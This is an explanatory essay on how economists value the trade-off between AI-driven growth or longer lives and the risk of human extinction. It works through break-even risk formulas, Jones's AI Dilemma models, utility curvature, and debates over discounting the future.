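# Extinction risk against expected welfare: how to value the trade-off in long-term choices about AI

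## What is being compared, and in what units

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make people much richer and longer-lived, and it may also cause human extinction. Anyone who plans for both possibilities has to decide how much welfare a lower chance of extinction is worth. A safer path leaves people poorer, at least for a while, whereas a riskier path makes them richer or healthier if they survive but makes survival less likely. A percentage point of extinction risk and a percentage point of economic growth have no common unit, so economists and philosophers have had to construct one, and much of the disagreement in their results comes from how they did it.

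The choice takes three practical forms. A society can accept a risk in return for a benefit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI would speed up growth but might kill everyone, and works out when a planner should use it anyway. A society can also delay the benefit to lower the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers delaying AI far more capable than any human, and weighs the safety that researchers could gain by waiting against the people who would die in the meantime. Or a society can go ahead with AI and spend part of its present income on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how large that part should be.

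None of these includes an option free of risk. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that humanity would face other dangers without superintelligence. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. He is right that "safer" can only mean safer than something else. It is harder to say whether deaths from old age belong on the same scale as human extinction, and the answer depends on whose lives count.

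### Break-even risk

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out, over a stated period or from a stated event. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. The probability of existential catastrophe is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction over the same period or from the same event, and the two are not interchangeable.

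To rank the paths, an economist needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's welfare into one number. Jones uses a common one, which adds up the utility of each person alive at a given moment (a number for how good that person's life is then) and sums these totals over all time, counting later moments for somewhat less. Since nobody knows which outcome will occur, he then multiplies the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get expected welfare.

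Now write W₀ for welfare without the gamble, W₁ for welfare if the gamble succeeds, and p for the probability that it ends in extinction. Set the welfare of extinction at zero. The expected welfare of gambling is then (1 − p) × W₁, because the extinction branch adds nothing. Gambling and declining come out equal when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, which gives the break-even risk:

p* = 1 − W₀ / W₁

Suppose the safer path is worth 100 and a successful gamble 150. The break-even risk is 1 − 100/150, or 33 percent. A planner who maximises expected welfare accepts the gamble at a risk of 20 percent, where its expected value is 120, and declines it at 40 percent, where its expected value is 90.

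The unit can be any quantity that can be summed. Bostrom's simplest model uses years of life. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. This figure is so high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the same formula would give 33 percent.

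The formula also covers delay. Suppose acting now carries a 20 percent extinction risk and offers a prize of 150, while waiting cuts the risk to 10 percent but reduces the prize to 140. Acting now has an expected value of 120 and waiting has 126, so waiting is better. If the safer path also has a 10 percent extinction risk, its expected value drops from 100 to 90, and the break-even risk of the original gamble rises from 33 to 40 percent.

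The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of W₀ to W₁. Multiplying both numbers by a trillion, because the future might hold a trillion times more people, leaves it at 33 percent. A large future makes the planner more cautious only if much of its welfare is the same on both paths. Suppose the gamble adds 50 units this century, and survivors on either path then enjoy another 1,000 units. The comparison is now 1,100 against 1,150, and the break-even risk falls to about 4 percent.

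### Where the zero lies

Adding 50 to every outcome, extinction included, doesn't change the choice. Changing how far ordinary life stands above extinction does, because the more people have to lose, the less risk they should run for a given gain. If extinction has welfare D, the break-even risk is (W₁ − W₀) / (W₁ − D). With W₀ at 100 and W₁ at 150, setting extinction at zero gives a break-even risk of 33 percent. If extinction is as bad as −100, the break-even risk falls to 20 percent. If extinction is at +50, because a life at level 50 is no better than no life at all, the break-even risk rises to 50 percent.

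So a model needs some evidence on how good present life is compared with death. Most economists take that evidence from the labour market.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose two jobs differ only in danger and pay. Each year, one carries an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death and pays $100 more, which is just enough to make a worker take it. Among 100,000 such workers, we would expect one extra death a year, and together they receive $10 million for bearing the risk. That sum is the value of a statistical life, which is the money people trade for small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page on how the US Environmental Protection Agency appraises pollution rules, uses the same arithmetic. Of the 26 studies behind the agency's standard figure, 21 were studies of wages and risk.

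*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) puts the estimates at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime income or consumption. Most of the recent American figures it lists are around $10 million, but one study of soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist found only $3 to $4 million.

Jones uses the $10 million figure to set how far the value of present life is above zero. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, it works out to $250,000 for each year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

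The value of a statistical life is not a price for humanity. EPA states that it does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death, and that the agency's rules typically change risks by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Martin and Pindyck expect people to pay far more than the standard rate to escape a large chance of dying, though nobody can pay more than they have. The figure also makes no sense as a payment by a whole country, because at $10 million a person the American population would be worth more than a century of the country's output. Jones values a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per person, and that risk is already ten times the top of the range EPA describes.

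The workers each put a value on their own death, in a world where their family, country and species would carry on. According to the EPA's guidelines for economic analyses (2024), an ideal value would come from the affected population and fit the type of risk. Wage studies don't cover the risk of everyone dying together, and wages include no payment to people not yet born. Jones therefore handles future generations in a separate term, which he sets to zero in his baseline.

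Some authors express the trade-off as a share of consumption instead of a break-even probability. Martin and Pindyck find that a society would permanently give up more than 10 percent of its consumption to remove the threat of major pandemics. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) applies the same measure to extinction from AI. The two measures carry much the same information, but a share of consumption is easier to compare with a budget.

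### Why the curvature of utility matters so much

An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The curvature of utility, written gamma (γ), measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. In the function that Jones and most macroeconomists use, utility at consumption c is

- ū + log c when γ = 1
- ū − 1/c when γ = 2

where ū is a constant. With γ = 2 the constant is indispensable, because −1/c is always negative and death, at zero, would otherwise count as an improvement. Let today's consumption be 1 and today's utility be 6, as the wage evidence suggests. Then ū is 6 in the logarithmic case and 7 when γ = 2.

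With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to utility, however rich people already are, so utility has no upper limit. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125. Even infinitely many doublings would add only 1 in total, so utility never exceeds 7. Utility has a limit for any γ above 1, because the consumption term is negative and rises towards zero as people get richer, so utility can never exceed ū.

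The table applies the break-even formula to a single, permanent jump in consumption. For simplicity, consumption on the safer path stays at today's level for ever. Growth on that path would lower every finite entry.

| Consumption multiplied by | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| no limit | 100% | 14% |

The choice of γ hardly matters if consumption only doubles, but it matters more than almost anything else for the gains that people hope for from advanced AI. A planner with γ = 1 would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited consumption, while a planner with γ = 2 would refuse once the risk of death reached one in seven.

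The evidence conflicts on which value of γ is right. Martin and Pindyck note that research in finance and macroeconomics puts γ between 2 and 5. They also note that the value of a statistical life rises by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent when income rises by 1 percent, and that this does not fit a γ above 1. With the numbers used here, 1 percent more consumption would raise the value of a life by about 2.2 percent at γ = 2, and by about 1.2 percent even at γ = 1. Wage data can therefore help estimate how much people value life at today's income, but they give little support to the curve used to extend the calculation to incomes a hundred times higher.

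### Hazard rates and cumulative risk

A break-even risk is one probability for the whole gamble. Forecasters and regulators often state the danger as a hazard rate instead: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the conversion. Add up the hazard over the period to get the cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe within the period is then

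1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a cap of about this size, 1 percent a month, on the existential risk that each leading AI company may create.

Adding the monthly risks would have given 12 percent, which is close enough for one year. Over ten years it would give 120 percent, which is impossible, while the formula gives 70 percent. Addition fails because a catastrophe can strike in the second year only if none struck in the first. The formula can also be solved for time, to show how long a society can face a given hazard before the total risk reaches the break-even level. In the case of 100 against 150, a hazard of 0.01 a month reaches the break-even risk of 33 percent in about 40 months.

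Hazard rates suit state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given technological condition. People incur transition risk once, by moving to a new technology, so it is already a single probability and needs no conversion from a rate.

### What every comparison assumes

Any figure for an acceptable extinction risk depends on assumptions about the following, whether or not its author states them. The numbers below continue the example of 100 against 150.

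- How large the benefits are. If success is worth 300, the break-even risk is 67 percent.
- How much later welfare counts. With 1,000 units of shared future welfare the break-even risk was 4 percent. Discount that future to a tenth of its size and it becomes 20 percent.
- What other risks lie ahead. If something else would probably destroy humanity soon afterwards, most of the 1,000 units were never there to lose.
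- Who counts. A planner who considers only people alive today may leave the 1,000 units out altogether, which brings the break-even risk back to 33 percent.
- What attitude to take to risk. Expected welfare as Jones computes it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people see these as different, and that their view could justify more caution.
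- How probable extinction is. Jones describes the yearly risks in his first model as "completely made up"; surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A 5 percent risk is far below a break-even of 33 percent and just above one of 4 percent.

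## How much risk faster growth and longer lives would justify

The values of 100 and 150 in the earlier examples were arbitrary. To choose better values, a planner needs a growth rate, a death rate and some measure of how good life is now. Jones combines these in two models. In the first, society chooses how long to use a dangerous technology, and in the second, it decides once whether to adopt the technology permanently.

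### When to switch a dangerous technology off

Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow at rate g for as long as society uses it, and each year of use carries an extinction hazard δ. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society chooses T and takes the whole risk immediately, and the survivors each consume c₀e^(gT) forever. T is therefore closer to a measure of how intensively society uses AI than to a length of time.

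With a constant population N and a discount rate ρ (rho), expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect which T is best. A planner stops at the same point no matter how much they care about the distant future.

Now consider running the AI a little longer. The cost is a chance δ of losing u(c), the utility of being alive at the current level of consumption. The gain is g × c extra units of consumption, each worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The planner should carry on while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

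u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into consumption, and dividing by c then expresses it as a multiple of a person's annual consumption. If we call this value v(c), the rule is to use AI until v(c) rises to g/δ.

For the United States today, v is about 6, based on the wage evidence. With today's consumption set at 1, v(c) is 6 + log c when γ = 1 and 7c − 1 when γ = 2, so both equal 6 at c = 1. This starting value determines whether to use AI at all. If g/δ is below 6, life is already too valuable to risk for growth, so at 10 percent growth the planner should never switch on an AI whose hazard exceeds about 1.7 percent a year. This limit is the same for every γ, which affects only how far to go after starting.

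Jones works out the consequences for growth of 10 percent a year and two possible hazards.

| γ | Consumption multiplied by (hazard 1%) | Years of use (hazard 1%) | Total extinction risk (hazard 1%) | Years of use (hazard 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

At a hazard of 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so the planner stops when v has risen from 6 to 10. With γ = 1, log c must rise by 4, which means consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 percent annual growth, and the extinction risk over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ = 2, the planner stops when 7c − 1 = 10, so c is only 11/7, or 1.57. The average American would be consuming about $2.2 million a year at the stopping point with γ = 1, and about $63,000 with γ = 2. For comparison, American output per person has grown roughly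 18-fold since 1870.

At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and no planner in the table uses AI. Jones stresses how abrupt this is with log utility, where doubling the hazard from 1 to 2 percent takes the planner from accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction to not using AI. Between those two hazards, though, the optimal period of use falls gradually. At 1.5 percent, the same formula gives just under seven years of use and a total risk of about 10 percent.

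With log utility, the planner accepts more total risk as the technology gets safer, because the cumulative hazard it accepts is 1 − 6δ/g. If the hazard is halved to 0.5 percent, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, accepting a total risk of 50 percent for a millionfold increase in consumption. As the hazard approaches zero, total risk approaches 63 percent, because each further year adds little risk and utility keeps rising with consumption. With γ = 2, utility has an upper limit, and no combination of growth rate and hazard takes total risk above about 5.4 percent. The assumption that a safer technology must make the world safer therefore depends on something like γ = 2.

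The result also depends on setting v at 6. If the value of a statistical life were $4 million, the upper figure from the study of re-enlisting soldiers, v would be 2.5. A planner with log utility, who refused the 2 percent hazard when v was 6, would then accept it for 25 years, for a total risk of 39 percent.

### One gamble, taken once

The second model replaces the yearly hazard with a transition risk. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption brings a single, immediate probability that everyone dies. Jones solves for the break-even value of this probability, which he calls the cutoff, so he no longer has to guess how dangerous AI is. He also lets consumption grow on both paths, by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it.

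Deaths reduce the number of people who enjoy later consumption and births increase it, so the planner adds the mortality rate to the discount rate and subtracts the birth rate. Jones sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1 percent. People die at a rate of 1 percent a year, so the planner discounts the welfare of the whole population at 2 percent a year.

For γ = 2 the calculation is short. Utility is 7 − 1/c, and the two parts can be summed separately.

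- A constant 7 a year, discounted at 2 percent, is worth 7/0.02 = 350.
- Without AI, the deduction 1/c starts at 1. It shrinks by 2 percent a year because consumption grows and by another 2 percent because of discounting, so it totals 1/0.04 = 25. Welfare without AI is 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI, the deduction shrinks by 10 percent a year through growth and 2 percent through discounting. It totals 1/0.12 = 8.3, which leaves welfare at about 341.7.

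The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI made consumption infinite on the first day, the deduction would vanish and welfare would be 350, for a break-even risk of 7.1 percent. Faster growth can therefore add at most 25 to welfare. The limit for γ = 2 in the earlier table was 14 percent because the safer path there had no growth. Here, ordinary growth of 2 percent removes half of the deduction without help from AI.

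Jones reports these break-even risks for each combination of growth and mortality:

| γ | 10% growth, mortality 1% | 10% growth, mortality 0.5% | Infinite consumption, mortality 1% | Infinite consumption, mortality 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility, under which the break-even risk for infinite consumption would be 100 percent, as in the earlier table. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 account from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he says that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity", meaning infinite growth. That is nearly right for γ = 2, where the break-even risks are 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 7.1 percent for a singularity, but for γ = 1.01 they are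 35 and 93 percent.

All of these figures come from the November 2023 working paper, and at least one seems to have changed before the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), was published. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of lecture slides, summarizes the journal article's findings as a 33 percent risk with log utility, "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, and 25 percent when AI halves mortality and γ is 3. The 33 percent matches the working paper and the 25 percent is close to it. The "2% or less" doesn't match, since the working paper has 4.9 percent for γ = 2 in one model and 4 percent in the other.

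The likely reason is a revision of the second model. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, describes a version in which people discount their own later years at one rate and the planner discounts future generations at another. With both rates at 1 percent, a constant number of births and the other numbers as before, a rough reconstruction gives 2.2 percent for γ = 2, which is close to the figure in the slides. This version gives more weight to later generations, who would be rich anyway through ordinary growth. The 4.9 percent is therefore best quoted as the working paper's figure. In both versions, the acceptable risk is a few percent or less if γ is 2 or more and AI's only benefit is higher consumption.

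### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

The largest change in the table comes from mortality. If AI halves the death rate to 0.5 percent, the planner's overall discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. The constant 7 a year is then worth 7/0.015 = 466.7, and the deduction, with 10 percent growth, is 1/0.115 = 8.7. Welfare is therefore 458, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent, compared with 4.9 percent without the fall in mortality.

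Welfare in this model is the number of years that people live multiplied by how good each year is. When γ = 2, money can raise the quality of a year from 6 to at most 7, but the number of years has no such limit. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both change people's chance of being alive. A summary of his May 2023 lecture at Markus’ Academy calls the trade-off "lives vs lives". The planner counts a death at 60 the same whether cancer or AI causes it, and tries to minimize the total chance of dying.

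If we ignore consumption and treat every year of life as equally good, the break-even risk is the cut in the death rate divided by the old overall discount rate. Here that is 0.5/2, or 25 percent. Houlden reports the same figure as an analytical result for a doubled lifespan. Once mortality halves, nearly all the benefit comes from extra years, so the curvature of utility matters little and the figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 almost coincide.

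The same division shows that permanently cutting the death rate by just a tenth, from 1 to 0.9 percent, justifies a 5 percent extinction risk even with no extra growth. For γ = 2, that is the most risk the planner would accept for permanently raising growth from 2 to 10 percent. If this is right, AI's effect on output matters less to the trade-off than how much medical progress it would bring that wouldn't happen otherwise.

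Correcting the model's crude demography strengthens the result. Its constant death rate of 1 percent gives everyone another 100 years on average, including people who are already 80. If people now alive have about 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, the death rate is 2.5 percent, and halving it would justify a risk of 1.25/3.5, or 36 percent.

A more serious worry is that some of the gain might come from extra births, since Jones holds the birth rate constant and people who live longer therefore have more descendants. He answers with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives a fixed span. Doubling that span doubles the population and, with no discounting, justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. The result therefore doesn't depend on extra births, although the planner must count additional years of life at full value.

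The acceptable risk also depends on how a planner values population size. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a pseudonymous blog post, replaces the fall in mortality with a rise in population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. On harsimony's settings, the acceptable risk was 30 percent in Jones's original model. In the modified model, it is 52 percent if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36 percent if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent if it follows a more sharply curved function of population.

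The 36 percent figure is doubtful. To get it, harsimony sets the starting population to 1, arguing that shifting a utility function changes nothing. But a shift does matter when the value of extinction stays fixed at zero. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so today's population contributes nothing to welfare and all the value comes from growth. With eight billion people, the logarithm starts at about 23, extra growth adds little to it, and the acceptable risk would be far lower. The range from 8 to 52 percent still shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the rule for counting people.

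### Richer and poorer people

The value of a year of life rises with consumption, so the result of the stopping rule depends on a person's income. Jones concludes that poorer people should be more willing to take the gamble, because a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to them. His formulas give the following results when AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year.

| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, γ = 1 | Value of a year of life, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable hazard, γ = 1 | Highest acceptable hazard, γ = 2 |
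|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 6 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 6.7 | 13 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

With γ = 2 and a hazard of 1 percent a year, everyone would want to stop AI once their consumption reached about $63,000, so people who start with less would want to run it for longer. Somebody at $20,000 would want more than 11 years of AI, at a total extinction risk of 11 percent. Somebody at $40,000 would want 4.5 years, at a risk of 4 percent, and somebody at $80,000 would want none. They all face the same extinction risk, so they can't each choose the amount they prefer.

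In the SIEPR account Jones applies the point to countries and suggests that poorer ones may tolerate more AI risk than the United States. The direction is plausible, but the formula for γ = 2 breaks down at the low consumption levels he has in mind. Below a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, 7 − 1/c is negative. Taken literally, this makes such lives worse than death, and a planner would count the extinction of the people living them as a gain. The formula also values a year of life at less than a year's consumption when consumption is below about $11,400. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that this can't be right, because people have to be alive to consume anything. With log utility this second problem arises only below about $270 a year, but income then makes much less difference to the acceptable risk.

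The finding also depends on the gains reaching the poor. Both models have a single growth rate for everybody. If AI mainly enriched the companies that train it and the owners of the computers it runs on, a farmer in a poor country would bear the same extinction risk for a much smaller benefit.

People also differ in γ, and Jones worries about who decides, because the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. Their wealth should make them more cautious, but with log utility the effect is slight. Someone with log utility who consumes $4 million a year would still accept a hazard of 0.9 percent, more than a person with γ = 2 would accept at $80,000 a year.

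### How far the results depend on their premises

**The curvature of utility.** Jones favours γ above 1, partly because much of the economics literature does and partly because he finds it unappealing to accept near-certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. The second reason is based on the answer that γ produces. That is a fair basis for rejecting a utility function, but it means that the low cutoffs are not independent evidence for caution. A γ above 1 also doesn't guarantee a low cutoff. harsimony puts measured values around 1.5, and at 1.5 the second model gives a break-even risk of 10 percent for fast growth and 17 percent for infinite consumption. A lower value of life also raises the break-even risk. With γ = 2 and a year of life worth 2.5 years of consumption, it rises from 4.9 percent to 10 percent.

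*The Economics of p(doom)* includes a more basic caveat. The same parameter describes both how willing one person is to shift consumption between years and how willing humanity is to risk its existence. The two may differ, and nobody has measured the second.

The ceiling may also rise. Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person could live better today than 1,000 years ago, because there are more things to buy. If new products raise the maximum welfare that money can buy, then ū is not constant. If AI immediately raised ū by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, and ordinary innovation did not raise it, the break-even risk with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth would go from 4.9 to about 14 percent. So Jones's finding that a singularity has modest value depends on AI supplying more of the same goods.

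Growth of ten percent a year would be five times the American average of the last 150 years, and Jones says he chose that rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. His later work suggests that faster growth would take longer to arrive. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he expects rapid progress in AI but only a modest addition to growth in the medium term, because of what he calls weak links, tasks that machines can't yet do well and that hold back everything that depends on them. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), slides that include simulations made with Christopher Tonetti, concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

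Slower growth weakens the case for using AI in both models. If AI raised growth only to 4 percent, the planner in the first model would refuse a 1 percent hazard outright, since g/δ would be 4. In the second, with γ = 2, the break-even risk would be 2.5 percent. A delay would lower the break-even risk about as much. If society took the risk today but had to wait 20 years for growth to go from 2 to 10 percent, the break-even risk would be 2.3 percent.

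That second case matters because, as Jones argues in the 2026 paper with the same title as the slides, weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since an attacker has to break only one link to do great harm. An AI that was superhuman at software and ordinary at everything else could help somebody hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made anyone ten times richer. The working paper assumes that the benefits and the dangers start at the same time, which is too favourable to AI if his later argument is right. A delay affects the mortality result less. If the fall in the death rate also comes 20 years late, the break-even risk is still 21 percent.

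**Progress without AI.** In the first model consumption does not grow at all unless society uses AI, so AI gets the credit for every gain. Houlden lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year when AI is off, and spreads the risk over time instead of imposing it all at the start. For γ = 1.01, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 to 14 percent. In most of the other cases he tries, the change is modest. (He also lets the planner pause for safety research.)

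The second model allows for 2 percent growth without AI, but its more important assumption is that there is no medical progress without AI, so the death rate stays at 1 percent forever on the safer path. Suppose instead that ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in 50 years. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the break-even risk for an AI that halves it now would be 20 percent instead of 29. That is still a very large risk, but much of the benefit is now getting the lower death rate sooner, so the risk worth taking depends on how long people would otherwise have waited for it. Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces the risk worth taking for higher consumption but raises the risk worth taking for longer life.

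The first model uses made-up hazards, while the second requires judging whether the real risk is above or below the break-even figure. That is harder than looking up an estimate of the risk, because the sizes of the benefit and the danger are probably linked. Jones observes that the AI that could raise living standards most is also the one most likely to pose an existential risk.

An invented example shows why the link matters. Let γ = 2, and suppose that AI is equally likely to turn out mild or powerful. Mild AI raises growth to 3 percent and carries no risk of extinction. Powerful AI raises growth to 10 percent and carries an 8 percent risk. The average risk is 4 percent, which is below the 4.9 percent cutoff, so a planner who compared only those two figures would go ahead. But expected welfare is 330 with mild AI and about 314 with powerful AI. The average is 322, which is less than the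 325 without AI. If the planner could first find out which kind it was, and adopt AI only if it was mild, expected welfare would be 327.5.

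## Discounting the future

Jones's second model discounts the welfare of the whole population at 2 percent a year. At that rate, the population alive a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as the population alive today, even if both live equally well. Most of the people who would never live because of extinction would have lived in later centuries, so how bad extinction looks depends heavily on the discount rate.

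Economists offer three reasons to give less weight to a later benefit. The people who receive it may be richer, so it adds less to their lives. They may also never exist. The third reason is pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later.

### The Ramsey rule

The rule that combines these reasons goes back to Ramsey (1928), who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey distinguished discounting money from discounting welfare. Anyone who can lend at an interest rate r must be equally happy with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because they can swap one for the other. Their indifference between the two sums doesn't show how much they care about later enjoyment.

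Ramsey showed that when a nation saves the right amount, the benefit of an extra pound falls each year by r minus the rate at which the nation discounts welfare. With the utility function that Jones uses, the same benefit falls by γ × g a year when consumption grows at rate g. Setting the two equal gives r = ρ + γg, where ρ is pure time preference. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), a consultancy's review of British practice, gives the UK Treasury's version, which has one more term:

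r = ρ + L + γg

- r is the rate for discounting extra money. At 3.5 percent, the Treasury's standard rate, £100 in a century is worth about £3 today.
- ρ is pure time preference.
- L is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the benefit, or the people who would have enjoyed it.
- γg is the effect of getting richer. Consumption that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. An extra pound then does half as much good as it does now if γ = 1, and a quarter as much if γ = 2.

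The table compares the Treasury's values with those of two rivals in the debate over climate policy. The economist Nicholas Stern led the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government. William Nordhaus, an American economist who builds climate models, was the review's best-known critic.

| | ρ | L | γ | g | Rate for money | Weight on welfare in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 0.5% | 1% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | 22% |
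| Stern | 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 90% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | none | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | 22% |

The last column uses only ρ and L, the terms that matter for extinction, because the growth term applies to money and not to lives. An extra pound does less good for a richer person, but that doesn't make their death a smaller loss. If the Treasury discounted deaths at the full 3.5 percent, a death in a century would count for 3 percent of a death today, mostly because the victim would be richer. The Treasury avoids this by using 1.5 percent for risks to life. Jones's models also leave out the growth term, because they calculate utility from consumption at each date.

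### Does welfare matter less because it comes later?

Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. As an exercise, he did include a rate that halves the weight of welfare every hundred years, or about 0.7 percent a year. Even at that rate, a person living a thousand years from now would count about a thousandth as much as a person living today.

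Ramsey's own theory shows that impartiality can require a very high rate of saving. He assumed a highest possible level of utility, which he called Bliss, and found that the rate of saving times the benefit of spending an extra pound should equal the gap between current utility and Bliss. In his illustration, Bliss is 8, and a family that spends £200 a year has a utility of 3 and gains 1/60 from spending an extra pound. A family with an income of £500 should therefore save £300, because 300/60 is 5, the gap between 3 and 8. He admitted that nobody would normally suggest saving so much. His model also leaves out inventions that make later people richer without anyone's saving, which he gave as a reason to save less.

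Ramsey had earlier told a private Cambridge society that he did discount the future, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023). The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that the talk and the paper are consistent because Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a rate for public decisions in the paper.

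The case for a positive discount rate usually starts from how people behave. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, distinguishes two versions. In one, a democratic government should discount as its citizens do. In the other, public investments should earn what private ones earn, so the market sets the rate. These approaches can give very different rates. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted by 33 percent a year on average, whereas economists who fit models to whole economies use about 5 percent. At 33 percent, welfare 25 years away would have less than a thousandth of the weight of welfare today, and no government plans pensions or forests on that basis.

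Nordhaus took the market approach and devised an example to show what Stern's near-zero rate implies. In it, scientists find a flaw in the climate that will reduce consumption by 0.1 percent every year, starting in 200 years and continuing forever. On Stern's assumptions, removing it would be worth giving up 56 percent of one year's world consumption now. The arithmetic is right, since the discounted future loss and a one-year cut of 56 percent both equal 0.82 units of log utility. With ρ at 1.5 percent and γ still at 1, removing the flaw would justify giving up only a third of a percent.

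The result is uncomfortable, though some of the discomfort may come from the idea that anyone could forecast such a small loss two centuries ahead and forever after. The market approach also has a problem when applied to extinction, because an interest rate reveals only the sum of the terms in the Ramsey rule. A return of 5.5 percent with 2 percent growth fits γ = 2 and ρ = 1.5 percent, but it fits γ = 2.75 and ρ = 0 equally well. The split hardly matters for a dam or a carbon tax, since the rate for money is the same, but for extinction it determines whether welfare in a century has 22 percent of its present weight or all of it. Market data also omit the preferences of the people whose lives are at stake in later centuries, since they have never saved or borrowed anything.

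A better defence of favouring the present appeals to partiality rather than claiming that later welfare is worth less. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, notes that on some ethical views people may give priority to themselves and those closest to them, even when something else would do more good. A generation could claim a similar permission, though this would more easily justify spending on itself than ending everyone else's prospects. Extinction is also irreversible, and UK government guidance issued after the Stern Review records Stern's conclusion that pure time preference is indefensible where a decision irreversibly moves large amounts of wealth from the future to the present.

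### Stern's allowance for extinction

Stern set pure time preference at zero but still discounted welfare by an assumed 0.1 percent a year, to allow for the chance of human extinction. That hazard gives a survival probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, over a century. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, has put the chance of extinction by 2100 at one in six, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, which implies a hazard of about 0.2 percent a year. The Treasury's L of 1 percent covers both extinction and lesser disasters that would spoil a project's returns. If it covered extinction alone, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving the century.

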